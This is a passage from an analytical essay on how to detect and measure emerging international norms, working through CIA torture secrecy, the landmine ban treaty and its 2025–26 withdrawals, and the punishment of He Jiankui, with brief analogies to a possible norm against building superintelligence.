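The CIA held its most important prisoners in "black sites", secret prisons in other countries. It had operational reasons for this secrecy. Al-Qaeda would not know whom the Americans had caught, and the host governments might not have cooperated if their role had been public. But the second reason partly depends on the norm, because the host governments had most to fear from people who thought the prisons were wrong.

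Officials also hid the programme from colleagues who posed no security risk. In an internal email of July 2003, which the Senate Intelligence Committee published in 2014, a CIA lawyer reported White House fears that Colin Powell, then secretary of state, would "blow his stack" if he were briefed. Powell had access to the government's most sensitive secrets, so the need to keep information from al-Qaeda can't explain why officials didn't tell him. They may have wanted to avoid a fight inside the administration, but they expected one because they knew the methods would look bad to a colleague who had not already accepted them.

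The CIA had also filmed some of its interrogations in 2002. In November 2005, a week after *The Washington Post* reported on the black sites, Jose Rodriguez, the head of the agency's clandestine service, had his staff destroy 92 videotapes. The agency later said the tapes could have exposed the interrogators' identities. But according to emails released in 2010, Rodriguez thought the criticism for destroying the tapes would be nothing compared with the reaction if the public saw them. The agency kept written records of the interrogations, so he was mainly preventing people from seeing what the records described. He may also have feared prosecution, since film would have been powerful evidence in court.

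### What happened after each exposure

Stimmer calls it covert exceptionalism when a government publicly affirms a norm but hides conduct that is hard to reconcile with it. The government wants an exception for itself without setting a precedent for others. Vague language is one sign of this. Bush, for example, repeatedly said that the United States did not torture, without explaining which kinds of treatment he counted as torture.

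The same administration could be precise when it wanted other governments to accept a new reading of a rule. In October 2001 it wrote to the UN Security Council that it was attacking Afghanistan in self-defence, cited the relevant article of the UN Charter, and described its targets. Many governments had previously rejected the American view that self-defence covered attacks on states that harbour terrorists. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can hide an invasion. But the administration could have justified the invasion as vaguely as it described its interrogations, and instead it made a detailed legal argument.

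The American government's account of the interrogations changed as more facts came out. In spring 2004 photographs from Abu Ghraib, a prison in Iraq, showed American soldiers abusing and sexually humiliating prisoners. The American and British governments apologised and blamed a few individuals. In June someone leaked Bybee's first memo, and the Justice Department soon withdrew it, saying that officials had never asked for authority to torture. That December the department's lawyers issued a replacement, which began by calling torture abhorrent and left out the comparison with organ failure. In a footnote, however, they wrote that the department's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new definition, so the treatment it had approved was still allowed.

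After the reports about black sites in late 2005, European governments asked for an explanation. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice travelled to Europe and promised that the ban on cruel treatment applied to American personnel wherever they were. The CIA reportedly hurried to close two sites in Eastern Europe. In Congress, Senator John McCain pushed for a law against cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. Bush threatened to veto it and then accepted it, but said in a statement that he would interpret it with the aim of protecting Americans from terrorist attacks.

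From 2006 officials became more willing to defend particular acts. They acknowledged that the CIA had waterboarded prisoners in 2002 and 2003, and said that the Justice Department had found the programme legal and that further attacks had seemed imminent. Bush still denied that any of this was torture. As denial became harder, the administration relied less on appeals to America's good character and more on the claim that the programme had prevented attacks.

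Officials also pointed to how carefully they controlled the methods. In secret memos of May 2005, Justice Department lawyers limited how often interrogators could waterboard a prisoner and required medical supervision. Following these rules would comply with a norm of harsh but careful interrogation, but under a ban on torture they were instructions for breaking it, so they aren't a sign of respect for the ban. For the same reason, safety tests aren't evidence of a norm against building superintelligence.

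The administration failed to persuade people whose support it needed. Spain stopped extraditions, and the Netherlands told its soldiers not to hand over Afghan captives in case the Americans abused them. Both main presidential candidates condemned waterboarding in 2008. In January 2009 President Barack Obama ordered the CIA to close its black sites and repudiated the earlier legal opinions. Stimmer concludes that the norm became clearer, because so many people had rejected the attempted exception and the United States eventually accepted their verdict. Lesch (*From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, 2023) likewise argues that violations can develop a norm, and studies how international institutions deal with them. In 2006 one such institution, the UN Committee against Torture, concluded that waterboarding and secret detention violated the convention.

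The conduct of European governments fits this account less well. The CIA had flown across Europe so often that some governments must have known what it was doing, but they said nothing until journalists found out. Stimmer argues that when important governments know about a hidden exception and keep quiet, their silence weakens the norm. An observer needs to ask who knew the secret. If governments share it and hide it only from their citizens, the norm may be strong among the public but much weaker among governments.

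### Disputing the definition and disputing the ban

Jennifer Dixon, who helped devise the measure of norm strength based on concordance and institutionalization, described in 2017 how governments respond when a norm threatens to embarrass them. Her main examples were Turkey's account of the Armenian genocide and Japan's account of the Nanjing massacre. She calls the practice rhetorical adaptation, in which a government uses the norm's own content to resist pressure or to make a violation look less like one. She distinguishes four types:

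- In norm disregard, the government treats the norm as irrelevant.
- In norm avoidance, it describes its conduct so that the conduct falls outside the norm.
- In norm interpretation, it reads the norm's terms in its own favour.
- In norm signalling, it professes support for the norm without applying it to its own conduct.

American officials used the last three responses. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld practised avoidance when he said the captives were "unlawful combatants" with no rights under the Geneva Conventions. Bybee's definition was interpretation, and Bush's general assurances were signalling. These three responses take effort, which is wasted unless the audience cares about the norm. Disregard takes almost no effort, so a government that practises it probably expects little criticism or doesn't mind it.

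Stimmer's distinction between frame and claim helps identify what was in dispute. In the argument that international law prohibits torture, so interrogators must stop waterboarding, the prohibition is the frame and the demand to stop is the claim. Bush publicly accepted the frame and disputed the claim, while Rumsfeld disputed the frame by denying that the Geneva Conventions protected the prisoners. A government can also dispute the facts. After a chemical attack in Syria in 2017, Russia questioned whether the Syrian government was responsible but did not deny that chemical weapons were forbidden. Stimmer thinks such factual disputes harm a norm less, because the parties might agree on the rule if they agreed on what had happened.

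Bybee's memo disputed how the ban on torture applied, but not its validity. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) uses the American case to show that a breach can even strengthen a norm, if the violator justifies it as a valid exception or other states condemn it. A norm erodes when breaches become widespread and people stop calling them breaches. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann also expect fewer disputes over application when a norm is precise and requires only restraint. The ban on torture is absolute and requires only restraint, so the long legal argument about its meaning looks more like a search for a way around it than an honest attempt to settle a hard case.

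Deitelhoff and Zimmermann use commercial whaling as an example of a dispute that moved from how to apply a ban to whether there should be one. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission adopted a moratorium that still allowed whaling for science and for aboriginal subsistence. By the end of the decade commercial whaling had stopped, partly because the United States had threatened whaling countries with sanctions. The argument later turned to the ban itself, which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think put the norm in increasing trouble.

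Scholars disagree about whether the ban on torture weakened in the same way. Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), a post on an international relations blog, describes the political scientist Ryder McKeown's view that American conduct was a case of "norm regress", in which even an internalized norm can die. McKeown also held that every public challenge weakens a norm, even if its defenders win. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann reject this because it treats every dispute as damaging to the norm.

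Later events give each side some support. In August 2014 Obama said, "We tortured some folks", which is an epigraph in *Normative Transformation, Prohibitions, and International Politics*. He could call it torture because he had already repudiated the conduct. That December the Senate Intelligence Committee published a summary of its report, which concluded that the methods had not been effective for getting intelligence and that the CIA had misled the White House and Congress about them. Dick Cheney, Bush's vice president, responded that he would use the methods again, but still denied that they were torture.

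Donald Trump went further while campaigning in February 2016, when he said torture works and promised to bring back waterboarding and much worse. He supported waterboarding even assuming it was torture, so he was disputing the ban's validity. Weeks later, after heavy criticism, he said he would not order officers to break the law. As president in 2017, he repeated that he believed torture worked but deferred to his defense secretary, James Mattis, who disagreed. By then Congress had restricted all American agencies to the interrogation methods in an army manual, and Trump did not revive the CIA programme during that term.

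McKeown's view therefore seems right about political speech, since a candidate could openly endorse torture and win, but wrong about policy, since the law and senior officials still upheld the ban. Trump's openness was a worse sign for the norm than Bush's secrecy, because Bush had behaved as though admitting to torture would be damaging.

### Telling stigma from ordinary secrecy

Governments and companies hide many things that nobody considers shameful. To tell whether stigma explains a secret, an observer can ask what they are hiding, from whom, and what they do once it is exposed.

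| Reason for secrecy | What people hide | From whom | What they do after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational need | Names, places and methods that would help an opponent | Opponents, but not trusted colleagues who need to know | Acknowledge the activity and go on protecting the details |
| Legal liability | Evidence and admissions | Prosecutors, courts and possible plaintiffs | Deny breaking the law or stay silent, and speak more freely once the legal risk has passed |
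| Domestic politics | Whatever would cost votes or funding | Voters and legislators | Defend the conduct to supporters and change position as opinion changes |
| Commercial advantage | Designs, costs and plans | Competitors | Confirm the work, and often boast about it |
| Stigma | The nature of the act | Anyone whose good opinion matters, including colleagues and allies | Deny, rename or apologise, even when the facts are known |

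By this test, the secrecy about torture had several causes. Operational need explains why the CIA hid the locations of its prisons, but not why officials avoided briefing Powell. Legal liability explains the memos and could explain the destruction of the tapes, but it is a weaker explanation for the euphemisms of later years. In October 2006 Congress narrowed the War Crimes Act and made the change retroactive, which reduced the risk of prosecution, but officials still avoided the word "torture". Some risk remained, especially in foreign courts, so this evidence supports stigma as an explanation but doesn't prove it.

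The reasons also overlap, as electoral caution and the nuclear norm did for Nixon. Legislators often make something a crime because people already think it wrong, so a legal motive doesn't rule out a norm.

When an AI company is secretive, the first explanation to rule out is commercial advantage. A company that keeps a model for internal use may be protecting its lead. Even if it is ashamed of something, an observer still has to find out what it is ashamed of. A company that advertises its goal of superintelligence but hides failed safety tests is responding to the control norm. If it published its tests but hid the goal, that would be evidence of a prohibition norm, provided it also hid the goal from people who could not use the information to compete.

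### Whether the indicator can count against a norm

A sceptic could object that this method finds an emerging norm whatever companies do. The researcher can read secrecy as a sign that a company feels the stigma, and openness as a sign that the norm is still young or that the company is challenging it. Neither secrecy nor openness would then help us tell whether a norm is emerging.

The objection is correct about researchers who reason this way, but they can avoid the problem with a little probability theory. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company trying to build superintelligence would hide the attempt 60 percent of the time if a prohibition norm were emerging and 40 percent of the time if one were not. Discovering a hidden attempt would then multiply the odds of an emerging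 norm by 60/40, or 1.5, while observing an open one would multiply them by 40/60, or about 0.67. Researchers who count hiding as evidence for the norm must therefore count openness as evidence against it, and the same estimates determine how much.

By these numbers, secrecy alone is also weak evidence, because companies often keep secrets even without such a norm. A more specific sign can be much stronger evidence. If companies would hide a bid from their own trusted executives 20 percent of the time under an emerging norm but only 2 percent otherwise, one such case would multiply the odds that a norm is emerging by ten. The researcher has to make these estimates before looking at the evidence, or the original problem returns.

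A country may act openly because no norm exists or because it rejects one, and whaling shows both. Before the campaigns of the 1970s, whaling countries hunted openly because few people objected, which shows that there was no norm against it. After the moratorium on commercial whaling, Japan killed whales under permits for scientific research. The scientific label suggests that a norm had formed, though the treaty's exception for research also gave Japan a legal reason to use it. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that Japan's Antarctic permits were not for purposes of scientific research, but Japan continued research whaling in the North Pacific and started a new Antarctic programme in 2015. In 2019 it left the International Whaling Commission and openly resumed commercial whaling, rejecting a norm that other countries still held. A researcher could tell the two kinds of openness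 apart by looking at how other countries reacted, because by 2019 Japan had to defend its decision against their criticism.

Researchers learn only about secrets that are exposed, so finding no hidden attempts to build superintelligence would be weak evidence that there were none. An open attempt that attracts investment and no criticism is much easier to observe, and it would count against the existence of a norm against building superintelligence.

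## Anti-personnel landmines: written rules and compliance that costs something

Treaties are easier to study than excuses or secrets, because anyone can read them and count their members. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person touches them or comes near. Scholars have long treated it as a model of how campaigners can create a norm. It has 162 members, but five European countries left between December 2025 and February 2026, so it is also a good case for studying how much we can infer about a norm from a written rule.

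### From a campaign to a treaty

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. International law then regulated mines but did not ban them. A 1980 protocol to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons required armies, roughly, to aim mines at military targets and keep records of minefields. Governments tightened it in May 1996, for example by requiring that mines scattered from aircraft or artillery self-destruct. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) explains that they went no further because the talks required consensus and the states that used mines most would not agree to a ban.

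Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, therefore bypassed the UN talks. In October 1996 he hosted 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa, and at the end he invited governments to return within fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. By May 1997, Finnemore and Sikkink report, 60 states supported a ban. Britain and France, which both produced mines, switched to supporting it in mid-1997, and South Africa's support under Nelson Mandela influenced other African governments. In December, 122 states signed the treaty. It entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty.

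Treaty members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their land, and they may not attach reservations. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that writing a norm into rules helps it spread, because the rules clarify what counts as a violation and give states procedures for coordinating their disapproval. Greece's deadline for destroying its stock passed on 1 March 2008, and Landmine Monitor (2025), the campaign's annual research report, still lists it as in breach. The written deadline makes the violation clear, but seventeen years of being publicly in violation have not led Greece to finish destroying its stock.

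### Scoring the norm at three moments

Scoring the two indicators in *Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations*, concordance and institutionalization, requires a scale. The table below uses illustrative cut-offs for the principle that no state should have or use anti-personnel mines. Concordance is low if fewer than a third of states accept the principle, medium if up to two thirds do, and high above that. Institutionalization is low if no binding rule contains the principle, medium if a treaty exists but is not yet in force, and high if states are carrying the treaty out.

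| | Before the campaign (1991) | At signing (December 1997) | Today (December 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States accepting a total ban | Almost none | 122 of about 190 (64 percent) | 162 of 197 (82 percent) |
| Concordance | Low | Medium | High |
| Written rules | Rules on using mines carefully | A complete treaty, not yet in force | A treaty in force, with deadlines, annual reports and regular meetings |
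| Institutionalization | Low | Medium | High |
| Permanent members of the UN Security Council taking part | None | Britain and France | Britain and France |

The low score for institutionalization in 1991 depends on distinguishing a norm against landmines from a norm of using them carefully. The 1980 protocol was binding, but it regulated how armies laid mines rather than banning them, so it was evidence of a norm of careful use.

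The scores for 2026 have a different problem, which is that they don't reflect the worst crisis in the treaty's history. Before the withdrawals, the treaty had 166 members, or 84 percent of states. That share has fallen by only two percentage points, and neither score has changed, because each state counts once and new members partly replaced those that left. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have joined recently, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). In a count of members, Tonga's joining offsets the withdrawal of Finland, which has a land border with Russia more than 800 miles long. Lebanon's decision means more than Tonga's, since Lebanon has fought wars on its own soil. To weight the members properly, a researcher would have to know which of them find the rule hard to keep.

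### What the United States gave up

States outside the treaty are a good place to look for costly compliance (keeping to a norm without being forced, despite losing something by it), because they have no legal duty to obey the ban. An observer has to show both that such a state followed the ban and that it thought it was losing something by doing so.

The United States suspended exports of anti-personnel mines in 1992 and introduced a UN resolution for an international ban in 1996. It didn't sign the treaty after other governments refused its request for an exception for South Korea, but it still used very few mines afterwards. American forces laid 117,634 mines in the 1991 Gulf War, about 28,000 of them anti-personnel, according to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Since then they have used anti-personnel mines only in Afghanistan in 2002, an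 expert told CBS News. In 2014 President Obama announced that the United States would stop producing and acquiring the mines and would not use them outside Korea, according to the Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines*.

It is less clear that this restraint required much sacrifice. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group, uses the same 2002 report to argue that the mines were of little use. The auditors found that the Pentagon had no data showing that American mines caused any enemy casualties in the Gulf War, and that commanders had been reluctant to use mines that got in the way of their own troops. FCNL campaigns for a ban and has an interest in this conclusion, but American policy is consistent with it. The United States mostly fought far from home, advanced quickly and controlled the air, so it could manage without mines. It insisted on keeping them in Korea, where it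 expected to defend a fixed line against a massed invasion.

So the United States followed the norm but claimed an exception where compliance would have required a significant sacrifice. This is still some evidence of a norm, because a government under no pressure would have had little reason to impose formal limits on itself. But the evidence is weaker than it would seem from a list of American concessions alone.

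Other non-members have a mixed record. Global Rift's article says that for years even the major holdouts largely avoided using the mines. That fits the United States, but Russia laid them in Chechnya and Myanmar's army has used them for decades. Landmine Monitor lists twelve non-members as producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing mines. The other eight may be inactive because of stigma or because they already have enough mines.

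### How American governments explained their reversals

In January 2020 President Trump cancelled Obama's limits. The White House said the limits could put American forces at "a severe disadvantage" in a conflict. It also said the new policy covered only advanced mines designed to reduce harm to civilians. President Biden restored most of the limits in June 2022, again with an exception for Korea, and said he aimed to join the treaty eventually.

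Then, in November 2024, Biden approved a shipment of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, and a second followed in December. Lloyd Austin, the defense secretary, said Russia had begun to lead its attacks with infantry on foot, and Ukraine needed something to slow them down. He added that Ukraine was already making its own mines and that the American ones would be safer because they stop working after a set period. FCNL replies that such mechanisms often fail, and cites the auditors' finding that self-destructing mines in the Gulf War failed at 150 times the rate the Pentagon had reported. Ukraine belonged to the treaty, so the United States was also helping a member break it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines Action Needed to Reinforce Ban* (2025) includes a photograph of mine survivors protesting at a treaty conference in Cambodia in November 2024.

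Biden's decision is more informative than Trump's because Biden had endorsed the norm. He followed it for two years, then broke with it when following it would have hurt a partner at war. Officials' careful explanation suggests that they still expected criticism and wanted to limit it, but the norm was not strong enough to stop the shipments.

The US government was much less apologetic about its latest reversal. In a memo of 2 December 2025, Pete Hegseth, head of what the administration now calls the Department of War (2025), described mines as a "force multiplier", removed all geographic limits and let senior field commanders decide when to use them. American mines must still destroy themselves within 30 days, and commanders must still take feasible precautions to protect civilians. The memo bases the duty to take precautions on the 1996 protocol, presents the 30-day limit as stricter than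 that protocol requires, and does not mention the Ottawa Convention.

American policy has therefore moved from a near-ban, with an exception only for the Korean peninsula, to careful use anywhere. The new exception covers every self-destructing mine in the world, which leaves very little of the ban. American conduct has so far changed less than the policy. CBS News reported that the mines found in Iran in 2026 were an anti-vehicle type, which the treaty does not cover.

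### Five countries leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland issued a joint statement to "unanimously recommend" withdrawal from the landmine treaty, according to Euronews' *Poland and Baltic states want to exit landmine treaty over Russia's military threat*. Finland followed two weeks later. Members must give six months' notice before leaving. The three Baltic states became the first ever to leave the treaty on 27 December 2025, followed by Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February.

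Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reports that all five withdrawing countries border Russia and gave the growing military danger from it as their reason. Russia never joined the treaty and has laid mines across Ukraine on a huge scale. Finland had once made a real sacrifice to follow the norm. Its army had long relied on mines to defend the border, so it joined only in 2012, and it then destroyed about a million of them.

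On the surface, these governments disputed only how well the rule fitted their situation. Finland said it remained dedicated to the treaty's humanitarian goals and would keep supporting mine clearance, according to European Interest's *Finland withdraws from Ottawa Convention to enhance its defence capabilities*. The Week's *Why are Finland and other nations leaving the land mine treaty?* quotes two writers at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, who attacked the ban more broadly, arguing that its "lofty goals" could not survive "the harsh realities on the ground".

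But the treaty was written to rule out exceptions for special circumstances, which is why members promise "never under any circumstances" and can't attach reservations. A government that wants an exception for war with Russia rejects the feature that makes the rule a ban. In Stimmer's terms, Finland kept the frame that mines do terrible harm to civilians, but rejected the claim that it must therefore do without them. Finland's humanitarian statements are evidence that it accepts a norm of careful use, but not that it still accepts the ban.

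The five governments gave notice and waited until they were legally free, which shows respect for treaties in general. They were also open about what they wanted to do next. Brussels Signal (2025) reported that Lithuania planned to start producing mines with Finland in early 2026. People who feel a stigma about an act seldom announce it in advance. By contrast, when Thailand accused Cambodia in July 2025 of laying new mines along their disputed border, Cambodia denied it and did not challenge the rule against mines.

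The treaty does not let a country at war leave until the war ends, so Ukraine says it has suspended its obligations for the duration. Landmine Monitor calls this unlawful. Ukraine's argument is still closer to the norm than Finland's, because Ukraine claims a temporary exception, while Finland has left with no date for return.

### How other countries reacted

Delegates from 126 states met in Geneva in December 2025, and many expressed "regret" over the withdrawals (Donmez, *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*, 2025). *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (Human Rights Watch, 2025) describes two earlier appeals to the five governments to reconsider, one from Axworthy and twenty other eminent people and one from a group of Nobel laureates. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, was "gravely alarmed".

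The withdrawals drew criticism but no penalties. *Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026) notes that Canada, whose capital gave the treaty its name, regretted the withdrawals but blamed them on Russia. Canada also leads the NATO force in Latvia, so Latvian minefields may one day protect its own soldiers. Penalties would have been hard to justify because the five states had used a legal right to leave. Even so, a government now considering leaving has learned that the diplomatic consequences are mild.

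Norway is the only European NATO member bordering Russia that stayed in the mine ban treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued in April 2025 that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma on mines and make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use them. Norway's decision is better evidence of compliance that requires sacrifice than anything the United States did between 1997 and 2022, because Norway could have left for the same reason as Finland. Its sacrifice is smaller than Finland's would have been, though, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long.

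### Counting members and counting costs

Many states can ratify a treaty even if the great powers don't. Even with 166 members, the landmine treaty did not include the United States, Russia, China or India. It still did a lot of good. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and the number of states with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024.

The withdrawals also show that treaty membership is a poor measure of a norm's strength until compliance requires a sacrifice. In 2021 seven European members had a land border with Russia and reason to fear it. Five have since left, Ukraine claims to have suspended the treaty, and only Norway still accepts the full obligation. A researcher who judged support for the norm by treaty membership in 2021 would have counted Norway and the other six equally as supporters.

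One could object that this test looks only at the hardest cases, since more than 150 other members stayed and only five countries had completed a withdrawal by late November 2026. Before the withdrawals, Steve Goose, a veteran of the campaign, hoped that the wider attacks on the laws of war were "a snapshot rather than an irreversible trend" (Goose (2024), in *International Campaign to Ban Landmines Presentation for Mine Ban Treaty Panel*). He may be right about most of the world, but few of the remaining members face a threat like Finland's, so staying has required little sacrifice from them so far.

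Promises not to build superintelligence deserve the same skepticism, since a company whose research is years behind gives up nothing by endorsing a ban. Such a promise starts to be informative when a company believes it could build superintelligence, sees a rival going ahead, and still holds back without a law to stop it.

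## Gene-edited babies: punishing a scientist for crossing a line

Unlike the governments that left the landmine treaty, which drew expressions of regret but no penalties, the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui went to prison. On 25 November 2018 he announced on YouTube the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. He had used CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen point, to try to disable a gene that HIV needs to infect cells. Children can pass such changes on to their descendants, so scientists treat embryo editing much more cautiously than editing the cells of a living patient.

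### What he hid, and from whom

Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that He Jiankui's team fabricated an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. Two women became pregnant, and one had twins and the other a single baby. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so the team had healthy people take the blood tests instead. The team called the project "AIDS Vaccine Research" on the consent form. It also washed the fathers' sperm, but doesn't seem to have told the couples that this alone prevents transmission. Neither twin had the intended genetic change.

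He Jiankui deceived regulators and patients. His university said it was "deeply shocked", and that he was on unpaid leave and had done the work elsewhere (KFF Health News). But he was much more open with fellow scientists. *The Untold Story of the 'Circle of Trust'* (Cohen, 2019) reports that a publicist he had hired later listed five dozen outsiders who had known or suspected what he was doing.

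This secrecy looks more like evasion than shame. He Jiankui hid the work from people who could stop it, confided in people whose opinion he valued, and announced the result publicly once the twins were born. He answered critics by saying, "We believe ethics are on our side". But he knew the rule. Chen and colleagues note that he had written, weeks before starting, that it would be "extremely irresponsible" to go ahead without resolving the safety problems.

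### The rules that already existed

China's rules dated from 2003, when a team there reported a pregnancy after moving the nucleus of one egg into another. The health ministry quickly banned both this technique and gene editing in fertility treatment, according to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*. Separate guidelines on stem cell research, issued the same year, prohibited implanting a genetically modified embryo. But these were ministerial guidelines, not laws. Zou, Li and Tao (2025) point out in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* that breaking the stem cell guidelines carried no specific charge or sentence.

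In 2015 the organisers of an international scientific summit in Washington had also declared it irresponsible to use edited embryos for reproduction until researchers had resolved the safety issues and there was broad agreement in society. This meets Jurkovich's test for a norm because it specifies an actor, an act and an ought. The prohibition was conditional, and a 2017 report by the US National Academies concluded that trials might be permissible after more research, for compelling medical reasons and under strict oversight.

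### From applause to prison

The website of the *People's Daily*, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, at first celebrated "a historical breakthrough", then deleted the story as condemnation spread. On 26 November, 122 Chinese scientists called the experiment "crazy" and unfair to researchers who kept to "the moral bottom line", according to Global Times. The next day, He Jiankui's own department at SUSTech condemned him in its *Joint Statement of All Faculty Members of the Department of Biology* (2018). The hospital listed as approving the trial denied taking part and suspected the signatures were forged.

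The organisers of a second international summit, about to open in Hong Kong, were slower to react. In the National Academies' *Statement from the Organizing Committee on Reported Human Embryo Genome Editing* (2018), they wrote only that it "remains to be determined" whether the work had followed existing guidance. More than 100 campaign groups, scholars and others then pressed them to condemn it (Center for Genetics and Society's *Civil society calls for “International Summit on Human Genome Editing” to condemn* (2018)). On 28 November, after He Jiankui had spoken at the summit, the organisers called his procedure irresponsible and found that it "failed to conform with international norms". Their tone may have changed because of the new facts in his talk rather than the pressure.

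On 29 November the government ordered his team to stop work. In January 2019 provincial investigators reported the forged papers and the substituted blood tests, and the university dismissed him. *The CRISPR Journal* retracted a paper on embryo editing in which his team had declared no competing interests, although he owned or part-owned several biotechnology companies. His paper on the twins had not appeared a year after the announcement, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019).

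On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about 430,000 dollars. One collaborator, Zhang Renli, received two years and a fine of one million yuan. Another, Qin Jinzhou, received a suspended sentence of 18 months and a fine of 500,000 yuan, as Asia Times reported. All three pleaded guilty. They were convicted of practising medicine without a licence, because China had no law against what they had done to the embryos.

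### What punishing costs the punisher

Sanctioning is the stronger form of third-party reaction, in which people punish a violator instead of only criticising them. It is better evidence of a norm when the punishers have to give something up, because people seldom make sacrifices to enforce a rule they don't care about. It is also better evidence when the punishers are bystanders, since victims have other reasons to retaliate.

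Observers seem to draw the same inference. *The source of punishment matters* (Chen, Zeng and Ma, 2020) reports two experiments with a game in which one player divides money with another. People who saw a bystander punish an unfair division were more likely to conclude that such divisions were unacceptable than people who saw the victim punish it.

The table ranks the reactions to He Jiankui roughly by what they cost the people who reacted, after allowing for what they gained.

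| Reaction | Cost to those who reacted | Were they bystanders? |
|---|---|---|
| Summit organisers condemn the work | Almost none | Largely, though the scandal threatened their field |
| Journal retracts a paper | Slight embarrassment | No, the paper had misled its editors |
| University dismisses him | Loss of a well-known researcher, but distance from the scandal | No, it was his employer |
| State prosecutes him | An implied admission that oversight had failed, but a better image abroad | No, he had deceived its regulators |
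| Chinese scientists denounce him on the first day | Some risk, since official media had praised him | Partly, since they feared for Chinese science |
| A confidant exposes him before the births | Lost trust and perhaps lost collaborations | Yes, in most cases, but nobody did it |

Prison was the harshest penalty for He Jiankui, but the state could impose it with little sacrifice. Exposing him early would have required the most sacrifice, and none of the people he had confided in did so. Chen and colleagues think earlier disclosure could have stopped the first pregnancy, or at least the second. They also understand why scientists kept quiet. The norm against editing babies competed with a norm against informing on colleagues, who tend to treat informers as troublemakers and private correspondence as confidential.

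Most of He Jiankui's associates received little or no punishment, apart from the two who stood trial with him. The Nobel laureate Craig Mello objected when he learned of the pregnancy, but remained an adviser to He's company (Choi and Marchione (2019), *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*). Rice University investigated one of its professors, Michael Deem, who has since left. Deem denies a report that he regularly received data from the gene-editing trial (Williams, *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*).

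A metanorm is a norm about enforcing norms. The campaigners who pressed the summit organisers were acting on one, but other scientists showed little sign of it in how they treated those who had known. Erickson (2019), in *Punishing the violators?*, found something similar among governments. Economic sanctions and arms embargoes are rare compared with the abuses that might justify them, and governments seem to accept that nobody has to punish a valued partner. Leniency towards a valued partner, or harshness towards someone who has become a liability, is therefore weak evidence of whether a norm exists.

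### Other reasons to punish him

He Jiankui had also committed fraud, endangered patients and embarrassed his country, any of which might have led to punishment even if nobody objected to editing embryos. *Defectors, not norm violators, are punished by third-parties* (Bone, Silva and Raihani, 2014), a laboratory study, gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Bystanders in a cooperation game punished players who contributed too little, and did so no more often when low contributions were unusual, so they seemed to be reacting to the harm rather than the breach of a norm.

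The fraud explains part of the reaction. The 122 scientists complained about the lack of a strict ethics review, and the summit organisers criticised the experiment's poor design, weak protection of patients and lack of transparency. But the organisers also wrote, in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018), that "any clinical use" of such editing remained irresponsible, which would include an honest trial. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov argued openly for editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he did not obtain official approval and has not gone ahead. So openness was not enough to get permission, although the authorities may simply have doubted that the method was safe.

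Harm to patients explains the prison sentence less well. Chen and colleagues describe a growing business in unproven stem cell treatments in China that local officials ignored. In 2016 a student, Wei Zexi, died after an experimental cancer treatment, and the health authorities suspended all unapproved treatments in the same high-risk class. The authorities therefore responded to a notorious case of harm but tolerated much risky medicine that attracted less attention.

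The remaining explanation is embarrassment, which fits the Chinese state's behaviour well. Official media praised the work until foreigners and Chinese scientists condemned it, and the Chinese scientists complained that it had damaged the country's reputation. But the work could embarrass China only because many people already thought it was wrong. As with Nixon and the nuclear taboo, a government can respond to a norm without believing in it. The embarrassment is evidence of a norm among scientists, and weaker evidence that Chinese officials shared it.

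Later legislation is better evidence about the officials' motives. A criminal amendment that took effect on 1 March 2021 made implanting an edited embryo an offence in itself, whether or not anyone had forged a document. Legislators may still have wanted to repair China's image.

The norm that He Jiankui broke was against starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. It did not forbid editing embryos for research, as the earlier case of Junjiu Huang helps to show. In 2015 Huang, a researcher in Guangzhou, became the first to report editing human embryos, using ones that could not develop into babies. Western journals rejected the paper and some scientists condemned the work, but leading Chinese ethicists defended it, and *Nature* named Huang among the year's important figures in science. Zou and colleagues report that laboratory editing has since stopped being controversial in many countries.

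### Companies that raise money for embryo editing

The norm against starting pregnancies with gene-edited embryos looked strong on concordance. In 2019 several prominent scientists, including the CRISPR pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, called in *Nature* for a moratorium on such pregnancies. A 2020 survey of 96 countries found none that allowed them and 70 with clear policies against them.

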